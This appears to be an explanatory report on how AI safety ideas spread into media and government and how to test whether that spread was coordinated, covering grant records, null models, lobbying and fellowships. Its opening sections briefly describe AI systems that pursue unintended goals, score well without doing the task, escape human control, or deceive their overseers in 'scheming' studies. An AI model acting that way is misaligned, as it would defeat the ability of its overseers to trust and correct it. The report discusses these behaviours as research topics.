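# How AI safety ideas reached the media and government, and how to test whether their spread was coordinated

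## The ideas, the organisations and the meanings of coordination

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Some people in the field worry most about catastrophe. They fear that AI systems could become more capable than people and escape their control, or help someone build a weapon, and that either could in the worst case kill everyone. Around 2010, the people with this worry were mainly members of a few online forums, some philosophers and very few donors. By 2023, newspapers covered it regularly, and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were seeking advice from people who held it.

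People now dispute how worry about AI spread so far, and in 2026 the dispute became political. Critics describe a coordinated campaign backed by a few rich donors. Many of the people they accuse reply that they share only beliefs and funders, and that the AI industry runs organised campaigns too. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because the two sides use "coordinated" to mean different things.

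### Four ideas and where they came from

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), sets out the usual argument that AI poses such a risk. More capable systems will act with more agency, meaning they will carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal without supervision. Resources help with almost any goal, so these systems will tend to gather them, which puts them in conflict with people. Supporters point to experiments in which a system learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

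Alignment is the technical work of making a system's goals and behaviour fit human values. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave it a specific agenda. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), that paper turned the philosophers' concerns into five engineering problems, including damaging side effects, systems that score well without doing the task, and the supervision of systems whose work people can't easily check.

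The other two ideas are policies. One is to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release or, more strictly, to make developers get a licence. The other is to slow or stop development. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA who studies the AI safety community, said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the people who want to stop everything until safeguards exist are a subset without much money, and that the community is very divided over regulation. So people who accept one of the four ideas may reject another. Many people accept that extinction is possible and work on alignment at a company that is building ever stronger models as fast as it can. Similarly, a law that requires testing is not evidence that supporters of a pause have won their argument.

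Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the fear of AI to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. The present movement started around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how his essays and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction drew many of today's researchers into the field. Their main meeting place became LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", people who try to reason more accurately. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, *From Paperclips to Bombs* notes, and readers' votes determine which posts are most prominent.

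Work at Oxford gave the ideas academic respectability. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about a machine that destroys humanity while pursuing the harmless goal of making paperclips. His Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Oxford was also one of the places where effective altruism began, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its early members mostly compared charities, and rated those providing malaria nets highly. Some then applied the same arithmetic to the far future, where a small cut in the chance of extinction looks enormously valuable if humanity could flourish for many centuries.

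Large-scale funding followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post that logs 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026, treats the meeting as the turning point because it led to an open letter and to the field's first big donor, Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main funders of this grant-maker, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the post's data, foundational and strategic work falls from 67% of events in the years to 2013 to 6% from 2024 on, while government bodies' share of the activity rises from zero to 24%. By the post's own account, these figures partly reflect how thoroughly the recent years were searched, but the overall shift from philosophy towards government is hard to doubt.

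The AI companies are also part of this history, which complicates any account of it as safety advocates against industry. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and is now one of their harshest critics, argued in a podcast discussion that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the same movement. Hendrix (2024) published the discussion as a transcript, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find its funding, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credits him with getting many people interested in human-level AI. Torres also said that without these ideologies almost nobody would be discussing such systems today. What the founders read can't settle that counterfactual claim, but it does show that the same body of writing led some people to warn about AI and others to start AI companies.

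### The framings that compete with extinction

A framing presents an issue so that one problem, cause or remedy stands out. Extinction has three main rivals.

The oldest of them is present harm. For example, hiring software trained on the CVs of white men marks down everyone else, and police arrest the wrong person because of a face recognition error. Researchers on bias and discrimination were studying such cases well before "AI safety" was a familiar term. Wang compares two American texts to show how much the meanings differ. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treats safety as protection from the harms of systems in ordinary use, including discrimination. California's bill SB 1047 was mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial damage. At the British AI safety summit in 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, argued for counting present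 harms by asking whether an abusive partner's deepfakes are not "existential" for the woman they threaten.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers and laboratories, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other side. They classified 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, and confrontation was more common on the ethics side. The 95.4% figure may overstate the divide, because a paper on a narrow technical question has no particular reason to discuss the other field. Still, readers who stick to the same literature will tend to end up with similar views and vocabulary without anyone coordinating them.

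Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that how a field is defined affects who counts as an expert and whom politicians ask for advice. They would define AI safety as all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) similarly objects to equating the field with existential risk, since much safety research deals with present systems.

The innovation framing puts benefits to medicine, productivity and growth first. On this view, delay also harms people, and anyone who wants a new rule bears the burden of proof. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society complained in Hendrix's discussion that people use "optimism" to shut down talk of harm. The remaining rival framing is the race with China, where the concern is which country will win.

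These framings mix easily. Wang argues that fear of extinction adds to fear of what would happen if China "won". Ahmed told Overthink that some people in AI safety themselves argue that if advanced AI goes badly, it had better be American. Transformer describes company leaders who warn that their own models could be catastrophic, then conclude that they must build them before somebody worse does. A single speech can mention extinction, innovation and China, so counting mentions of extinction won't show which policy the speaker is arguing for.

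### Ahmed and colleagues' account of how the ideas spread

The best-known academic study of the movement is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. "Epistemic culture" is a term from the sociology of science for the habits by which a group of experts decides what it knows. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that several overlapping groups (effective altruists, people concerned with the far future, researchers on existential risk) have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

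The study is qualitative. Ahmed said on Overthink that the team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and used them to see who was doing AI safety work. The fund vanished when his exchange collapsed in November 2022. From there the authors examined what the summary that Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, issued for a talk on the research calls four "core sites":

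- **Online community-building.** Forums let newcomers read, argue and earn a reputation. Career advice then turns interest into a job. The effective altruist careers site 80,000 Hours ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglect, and long told readers that AI safety scored well on all three.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely disaster is. A number travels well. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his forums on AI asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability of catastrophe.
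- **Research papers.** Much of the work appears first on forums or as preprints, without peer review, and others build on it quickly.
- **Prize competitions.** A sponsor names a problem and pays for the best answers, which draws in people who had never worked on it.

The four practices reinforce one another. For example, a student finds the forum, reads the forecasts, enters a competition, publishes a paper, and then takes a job at a laboratory or a think tank, bringing the ideas along. The authors say that spreading through companies, universities and policy organisations in this way gives the community a lasting voice in the debate about AI.

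The study is persuasive about how people come to hold these ideas and make careers of them, and little in it would surprise a member of the community. It is much weaker as evidence about influence or coordination. Anyone who starts from one funder's list of grantees will find people connected by that funder. By design, the study doesn't examine parallel communities in depth, so it can't show whether this one is unusually close-knit or typical of a young field. It also doesn't trace a particular idea step by step from a forum to a front page or a statute.

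The paper also comes from critics. Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both of Data & Society, edited the special issue in which it appeared, and Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf called the process unusual and said that earlier reviewers elsewhere had found a lot of this work too negative or too sweeping. He and Burrell attributed those objections to mainstream computing's dislike of any talk of power. They may be right, but friendly review is a reason to check the paper's interpretation carefully.

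Ahmed has gone beyond the paper in interviews. She told Hendrix that she hoped people who think the movement is "not that coordinated" would realise that it is. Asked about disclosure, she said that she and colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down links with effective altruism, but she didn't identify the posts. If the posts are as she describes, they are evidence that some people wanted to hide an affiliation. They don't show how many took the advice or what, if anything, those people had agreed to do together. Ahmed also described most of the people she has interviewed as very earnest.

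### The reply that every field starts this way

Defenders can fairly answer much of this by saying that new fields usually get going through clubs, fellowships, prizes and friendly foundations. The fullest version of this argument, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), predates the controversy. Muehlhauser looked at bioethics, the conservative legal movement, neoliberal economics, environmentalism and several others, and concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work.

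Muehlhauser's most detailed case is bioethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. Foundations funded the field early. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to pay for the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation helped to pay for the Kennedy Institute, founded in 1971, whose early staff wrote some of the field's founding texts. When commissions and courts needed experts, the bioethicists were ready, and they shaped early law on the subject. Muehlhauser credits the funding only in part, because the funders also "got lucky" and doctors had neglected the topic.

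His cases differ. Neoliberalism won through an explicit strategy that its backers pursued for decades, and it helped that the ideas suited rich donors. Environmentalism grew mostly on many small gifts. The claim that "fields are commonly built this way" is therefore true of some fields but not all. AI safety, with its few large funders, is more like those fields than like the environmental movement.

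Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy and chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk, where his employer expected to apply the lessons. The document therefore supports both sides of the argument over coordination. It shows that the methods are ordinary, and also that the main funder deliberately and publicly studied how to make a field grow. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* describes this aim just as openly, defining field-building as interventions to grow, shape or improve AI safety as an intellectual community.

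Ahmed accepts part of the reply. She told Overthink that when people ask her whether the movement distorts institutions such as think tanks and polling organisations, she says no, because it uses them as their designers intended. She added that "artificial intelligence" began as a label that John McCarthy devised when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. This makes field-building seem much less sinister, but it doesn't show that the field-builders acted independently of each other, since the founders of bioethics plainly did not.

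### Six things "coordinated" can mean

Strictly, people coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another through communication or a shared plan, whether open or secret. People also use the word far more loosely. The table lists these senses from loosest to strictest. The examples of hidden joint action and central direction are invented, and the others are based on cases in the sources above.

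| Sense | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Two students who have never met read *Superintelligence* and both go into AI safety | What each says and has read |
| Shared funder | Two professors each take an FTX Future Fund grant to get out of a term's teaching | Grant records |
| Exchange of information | Researchers post early results on LessWrong and others build on them | Posts, messages, shared drafts |
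| Openly declared joint action | Signatories put their names to a public letter | The letter |
| Hidden joint action | Three groups privately agree to release matching reports in one week and present them as independent | Private messages, contracts, witnesses |
| Central direction | A funder tells grantees what to argue and drops those who refuse | Instructions, and penalties for ignoring them |

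Sharing a belief or a funder is not coordination in the strict sense. People who behave alike without any arrangement are engaged in parallel action, and if one source (a book, a grant programme, the launch of ChatGPT) explains the similarity, their behaviour has a common cause. Exchanging information is the borderline case, and it becomes coordination once people change what they do because of what the others tell them.

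Evidence of coordination in one of the table's looser senses usually does not show coordination in a tighter sense, because the same evidence would exist either way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is an example. Transformer (whose main funder, it discloses, is Coefficient Giving) reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR would have these ties if it took instructions from somebody, but also if it simply hired from the small pool of people who know the subject. Distinguishing the two explanations takes evidence that only one would produce, such as an instruction to METR or a case where METR changed a finding to please a funder.

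A case can also fit one row without fitting another. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors treated FTX money as just another grant and never looked into the ideas behind it, so they shared the funder but not the belief. A public relations firm can run a hidden campaign for a cause its staff think is silly. A company directs its own lobbyists centrally, but if it registers them, it deceives nobody.

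This is why an accusation of coordination and a denial of it can both be accurate. Suppose a critic says a think tank is part of a coordinated network, meaning that it shares a donor with six other think tanks, hires from them and exchanges drafts with them. The director replies that the think tank is not coordinated with anyone, meaning that nobody outside it decides what it publishes. Both statements are true, but the critic and the director will each think the other is lying because they mean different things by "coordinated".

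The same test applies to the critics. The contributors to the *First Monday* special issue shared a broad outlook, read one another's drafts and published together around an agreed theme. There is nothing wrong with this kind of openly declared joint action, which is two rows short of central direction in the table.

### Influence, coordination and truth

People in this debate tend to conflate whether AI safety ideas gained influence, whether their spread was coordinated, and whether they are true. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

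Influence means that something turned out differently because of the ideas or the people who promoted them. The obvious rival explanation for a change is the technology itself. Ahmed recalled on Overthink that many sceptics at the edge of the community became worried only when they saw what ChatGPT could do. An editor who first ran a story on extinction in 2023 may have been responding to advocates, to ChatGPT, or to both. Organised effort also does not guarantee influence. Muehlhauser found that advocates of cryonics and of molecular nanotechnology went to the public before they had done much science, and disparaged researchers in neighbouring fields. The hostility that followed plausibly stunted both fields.

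The way to judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe is to examine arguments and experiments about AI. A donor's motives don't make an argument any better or worse. Some reasons for caution about the evidence are unrelated to campaigns. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot in which none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, this result is only indicative, and it concerns how well researchers have tested their claims, not whether the claims are false.

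Coordination does bear on truth in one case, when people treat the number of experts who hold a view as evidence for it. A letter with several hundred expert signatures looks like several hundred separate judgements, but it represents fewer if the signatories formed their views from the same few books and each other's posts, even if all of them are sincere. Transformer quotes researchers who make this complaint about studies of "scheming", in which AI models appear to deceive their overseers. They say that a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and that groupthink is a constant risk. The same discount applies to a joint letter from the movement's critics, or to several trade associations with the same member companies.

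## Following grants from funders to organisations

A shared funder is the easiest tie between organisations to prove, because funders often publish their grants. Critics of AI safety therefore tend to start with funding. Grant records are good evidence of who paid whom, how much and when, but much weaker evidence that the money changed what anyone said.

### From grant records to a map

The first step is to collect the grants. Coefficient Giving lists many of its grants on its website, and volunteers have gathered several funders' grants into public databases. American non-profits also file an annual tax return, Form 990, which gives their income, their spending and the larger grants they made. The public copy usually leaves out the names of a charity's donors, so researchers have to look for a gift in the giver's return. Returns appear a year or more late, and British charities and ordinary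 companies don't file them. Recipients' disclosures fill some of the gaps.

The researcher then has to work out who really got the money, because a grant's legal recipient is often not the project it funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists both in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Its $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute was payable to the Hack Foundation, and one legal recipient, Ashgro, Inc., is listed for eight different entries. Someone working only from tax returns would mistake Ashgro for a large AI safety organisation. Conversely, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, Open Philanthropy funded a single research project, led by Owain Evans, through grants to three organisations.

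Regrants can be counted twice. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a fund, which passes $7 million on to laboratories. Adding both sets of grants gives $17 million, but only $10 million left the donor. The researcher has to consistently count either the first payment or the last. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the EA Forum, warns that some of its rows overlap in this way.

Pledges need the same care, because recipients may not receive the full amount. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces only $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients before FTX collapsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, but $9.71 million of that was in matching pledges, which recipients collect only if they raise money elsewhere.

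Once the list is clean, the researcher maps the grants by drawing a line from each funder to every organisation it supports. The researcher then makes a second map, which is the one that misleads people, by joining any two organisations that share a funder.

### How many links chance would produce

If one funder supports six of ten organisations, 15 of the 45 possible pairs share that funder (6 × 5 ÷ 2 out of 10 × 9 ÷ 2), even if none of the organisations have ever spoken to each other. This calculation is a null model, which gives the amount of connection that would appear without coordination. Because a third of all pairs share the funder, a shared funder is weak evidence that any one pair coordinated. Even if every pair that secretly worked together shared this funder, such a pair would be only three times as likely to share it as a pair picked at random.

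The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, which makes 3,916 pairs of organisations linked by a shared funder. These links all come from one donor and one grant round, but a chart of them would look like a conspiracy. It would connect METR to a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell, and the RAND Corporation to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Twelve evaluators advised Tallinn in that round. Two of them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, also wrote the study that found that ethics and safety researchers mostly ignore each other.

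With several funders, the null model has to be run on a computer. The program keeps the number of grants that each funder made and each organisation received, shuffles who gave to whom a few thousand times, and counts how many funders each pair of organisations shares in the shuffled versions. If two organisations share four small and unusual funders when the shuffles typically give them one, the overlap deserves a closer look. Sharing Coefficient Giving is unremarkable, because it funds many organisations in AI safety.

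The usual measure of funding concentration, or how far a few donors dominate, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share. If three funders provide 60%, 20% and 20% of the money, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. The sum is 1 for a single funder and 0.1 for ten funders with equal shares.

*AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough 2025 figures of $400 million for Coefficient Giving and about $554 million for all funders, which makes concentration about 0.54. Two equal funders would make it 0.5. On the bulletin's forecasts for 2026, concentration falls to about 0.37, even though Coefficient would give $1 billion. The bulletin's estimate of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling the rise in the total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million.

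Counting government money lowers the measured concentration of funding far more. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes government money, about $159 million of it from the UK's AI Security Institute and its predecessor taskforce, and its itemised grants up to mid-2026 give a concentration of only about 0.15. The list omits much of Open Philanthropy's giving, but using the higher total that the post also reports raises the concentration only to about 0.19. It is therefore fair to say that a few donors dominate AI safety philanthropy, but not that they pay for nearly all AI safety work.

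### The main tallies

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI and crypto czar, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the accusation to the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic.

Weiss-Blatt's first total was smaller. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, published in Techdirt in December 2023, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She left out work on nearer-term concerns such as fairness, privacy and jobs. Her sources were funders' websites and two public databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from funders including the Survival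 and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants.

That total is believable. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put Open Philanthropy's grants alone at $330 million by 2023. (Campos founded SaferAI, which was itself in line for $311,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025.)

The later figure of over $1 billion is less reliable because it adds one organisation's own funds to grants that other organisations paid out. Weiss-Blatt explained in a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that two earlier totals of $500 million and $883 million had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists only $39 million in grants from the institute.

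Sacks then claimed that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion, citing polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This comparison can't isolate the effect of grants, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. Sacks also has a venture capital firm and has long argued for leaving the industry alone. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of all parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made what seems the better objection. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

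The funders' own figures have since made the argument about whether the total ever reached a billion out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 2026 projection is easy to confuse with the over $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025 across all its causes, including global health, which Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. More than $200 million of the 2025 total came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

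The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller and doesn't fund only AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the fund's 89 recipients by subject and averaged a strict count and a generous one. By that average, about $29 million of the $34 million went to AI.

A mapping project for MATS Research, which trains alignment researchers, started with the organisations rather than their funders. In spring 2026, a contractor tried to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), leave the totals to a formal MATS report but explain why any total will be imprecise. For example, Non-Trivial supports young researchers in several fields, and AI risk accounts for perhaps 10–25% of its work. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative works on other risks as well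 as AI, and also helps Coefficient administer grants. Staff are hard to count too, because funders often become advisers or leaders of the groups they support. Nick Fitz, for instance, appeared in senior roles at four organisations.

| Tally | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt | 2014 to December 2023 | About $500 million | Effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI |
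| Campos and Schiff | To 2023 | $330 million | Open Philanthropy's grants in the field |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | 2005 to June 2026 | $764 million | Itemised grants, including governments' |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | 2025 | $400 million | Coefficient's public grants from two of its funds |
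| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34 million | Recommendations for all causes, including matching pledges |
| *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* | Spring 2026 | Left to MATS's report | Organisations' staff and annual spending |

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. Even for one funder in one year, the total depends on what is counted. For 2024, Coefficient's own figure is $168 million, while *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives about $28 million because it counts only technical safety.

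### Industry lobbying and election money

Most of the grants pay for research and training, so comparing these hundreds of millions with what AI companies spend on lobbying would overstate the safety side's spending on advocacy. Michael Dickens reviewed 77 organisations for the think tank Rethink Priorities. His report's summary gives quick estimates that work on getting safety policies adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Dickens wants more money for advocacy and a halt to frontier development, so he has a reason to stress how little advocacy receives, but the lists of grants largely match his description.

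Company lobbying is hard to measure for a different reason. Firms that lobby the US government must report their spending, but only as one total for all subjects. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, and outsiders can't tell how much of it concerned AI. Spending is also a poor guide to success. *The Influence Machine*, a blog essay, quotes IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, as saying that his team had "simply outmaneuvered" the safety lobby, which had fewer ties in Washington. Lobbyists like to advertise their victories, but Padilla, at least, didn't think the safety groups controlled Washington.

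American charities may not support candidates, so election money goes through super PACs, which can spend without limit as long as they act independently of the candidates, and through 501(c)(4) groups, which needn't name their donors.

The industry side started with more money. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors, launched in 2025 with $100 million, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, is on the other side of the argument. By mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). Leading the Future had supported more than 40 candidates and still held over $31 million at the end of June. Greg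 Brockman, OpenAI's president, had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

These figures show that by the autumn of 2026 both sides had serious election money, and that the industry had used less of its own than its opponents expected. They don't show which side spent more, because the $48 million is money spent and the $31 million is money left over. Curi also doesn't name who compiled the first figure.

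AI companies are not all on one side of this contest. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the main pro-safety operation, on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. *The Influence Machine* reports that Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs. Objections to hidden donors on the industry side apply to these donors too.

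Some of the safety money was a response to the industry's political spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money and promote candidates. If other donors reacted the same way, they would have started giving at about the same time without coordinating.

### How the climate studies linked money to messages

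Sociologists have already traced grants to American organisations that oppose action on climate change. Brulle (2014), in *Institutionalizing delay*, combined tax data on the organisations' income with a database of foundation grants. He began with 118 organisations, according to EXEL Magazine's *Who's funding the climate change debate*, and ended with financial data on 91 of them for 2003 to 2010. Together they took in just over $900 million a year, of which he could trace about $64 million to foundations, mostly conservative ones.

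Brulle also found that funding became harder to trace. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Dark money dominates in climate change denial* notes that foundations connected with the Koch family and ExxonMobil gave openly between 2003 and 2007. After that, their traceable gifts dried up, while more money came through intermediaries that conceal the original donor. A map of grants will therefore miss the donors who most want to stay hidden.

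The $900 million was the organisations' entire annual income, and many of them also worked on taxes, schools or health care. People have often misread it as the annual budget for opposing climate policy. Counting all of RAND's budget as AI safety money would be the same mistake.

Brulle traced the organisations' funding but didn't analyse what they wrote. Justin Farrell, then a sociologist at Yale, did both in two papers that appeared online in November 2015 and in print in 2016. He identified 164 organisations and 4,556 people with ties to them, and gathered 40,785 texts the organisations had produced about climate change between 1993 and 2013. He also recorded which organisations had corporate funding, using money from ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations as the marker.

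In a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Farrell used software that sorts texts into topics according to which words tend to occur together. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have produced texts meant to polarise the issue. They also emphasised different topics from the other organisations, and their emphasis changed differently over time.

The second paper, by Farrell (2015) in *Nature Climate Change*, compared the organisations' texts with news coverage and with what presidents and members of Congress said. His measure was cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of numbers, such as word counts:

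cos(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the length of the texts. Suppose text A has "hoax" three times and "economy" four times, and text B has "hoax" four times and "economy" three times. The similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same mix of words. Farrell condensed the word counts statistically before comparing them, so that two texts on the same subject could score highly even if they used different words. Organisations with ties to the big corporate donors held stronger positions in the network, and their texts were closer to the language of news and politics.

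Farrell's study is much better than a chart of shared funders because it compares funded organisations with unfunded ones in the same movement. But its similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether a senator borrowed from a think tank, the think tank borrowed from the senator, or both were talking about the same bill. It also can't show why the funded organisations wrote differently.

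### Whether grants change what recipients say

A grant could lead the recipient's staff to drop a subject, adopt a phrase or soften a criticism because they want the money, or want it renewed. Or the funder might choose people who already agreed with it and would have said the same things without the grant. Choosing them still gives the funder influence, even though nobody is taking instructions, because a group with money can hire people and publish more.

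The funders' disclosures suggest that they do a lot of choosing among organisations. Nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants were for general support rather than particular reports. Its evaluators put numbers on how much good they expected extra money to do at each organisation. But Tallinn publishes his priorities, which according to *AI safety funder bulletin* include liability laws and off-switches for AI, so applicants can adjust their plans to match.

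Open Philanthropy's grants don't easily fit a single message. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and also supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder has called for all large training runs to stop. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument inside the movement about what the OpenAI grant achieved. Critics say it helped the company speed up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly later, and that the grant bought some influence over the company's approach to safety. People who know the grant well still disagree about its effect, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

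The evidence is clearer that funders shape which organisations exist and how big they get. Coefficient Giving openly says that it encourages grantees to make larger plans, and that it helps to create organisations it thinks should exist but don't. It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. When a funder helps to start an organisation, the funding's effect on its messages is harder to study, because there is no record from before the funding to compare.

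For organisations that published before their first grant, the test is to compare how their publications changed afterwards with how those of similar unfunded organisations changed over the same period. The best comparison group is applicants who narrowly missed out. Suppose the share of funded groups' publications that mention extinction rises from 20% in the two years before the grant to 35% in the two years after. If ChatGPT came out in between and the share for the unsuccessful applicants rose from 20% to 32%, the grant explains only about 3 of the 15 points.

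If funders merely choose groups that agree with them, the funded groups should already sound like the funder before they apply, and their language should change no more afterwards than that of applicants that narrowly missed out. If grants change messages, the language of funded groups and of those applicants should diverge after the award and perhaps converge when the money stops. The "before" period has to end before the funder invites applications, or it will include groups that had already changed their language in the hope of a grant.

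FTX's collapse in November 2022 is close to a natural experiment. Its grants stopped for reasons unrelated to what the recipients had written, so any who had been writing to please the funder no longer had a reason to. ChatGPT came out the same month, so this test would also need a comparison group.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI safety grants. The main obstacle is that funders publish the applications they accept but not those they reject. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators already score applications numerically, so it could fairly easily identify the applications it narrowly rejected and give researchers the list. AI companies that fund think tanks and university laboratories could do the same.

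## Placing advisers in government and think tanks

Some grants fund fellowship programmes, which pick experts, train them, and pay their salaries while they work full-time for a senator, a government department or a think tank. Congress took on science fellows this way for decades with little controversy. The practice became controversial in 2023, when reporters found that effective altruist donors and technology companies were both funding fellows who worked on AI policy.

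### How the Horizon fellowship works

The best-known programme belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington. It was first named after its funder, Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, in grants to fellows and some of their hosts. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the programme's origins in an interview, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had helped to launch a think tank at Georgetown University, where he kept meeting AI experts who wanted to work in policy but looked too risky to hire. He had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy, the think tank's main funder, agreed to house a trial fellowship. Horizon became a separate organisation after one cycle.

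Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the call for the 2027 cohort, which describes each stage. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. They need to know their technology but don't need policy experience. From January to March, fellows train part-time online in how the federal government works and how to write for it, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they look for a host. They choose which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and most get several offers.

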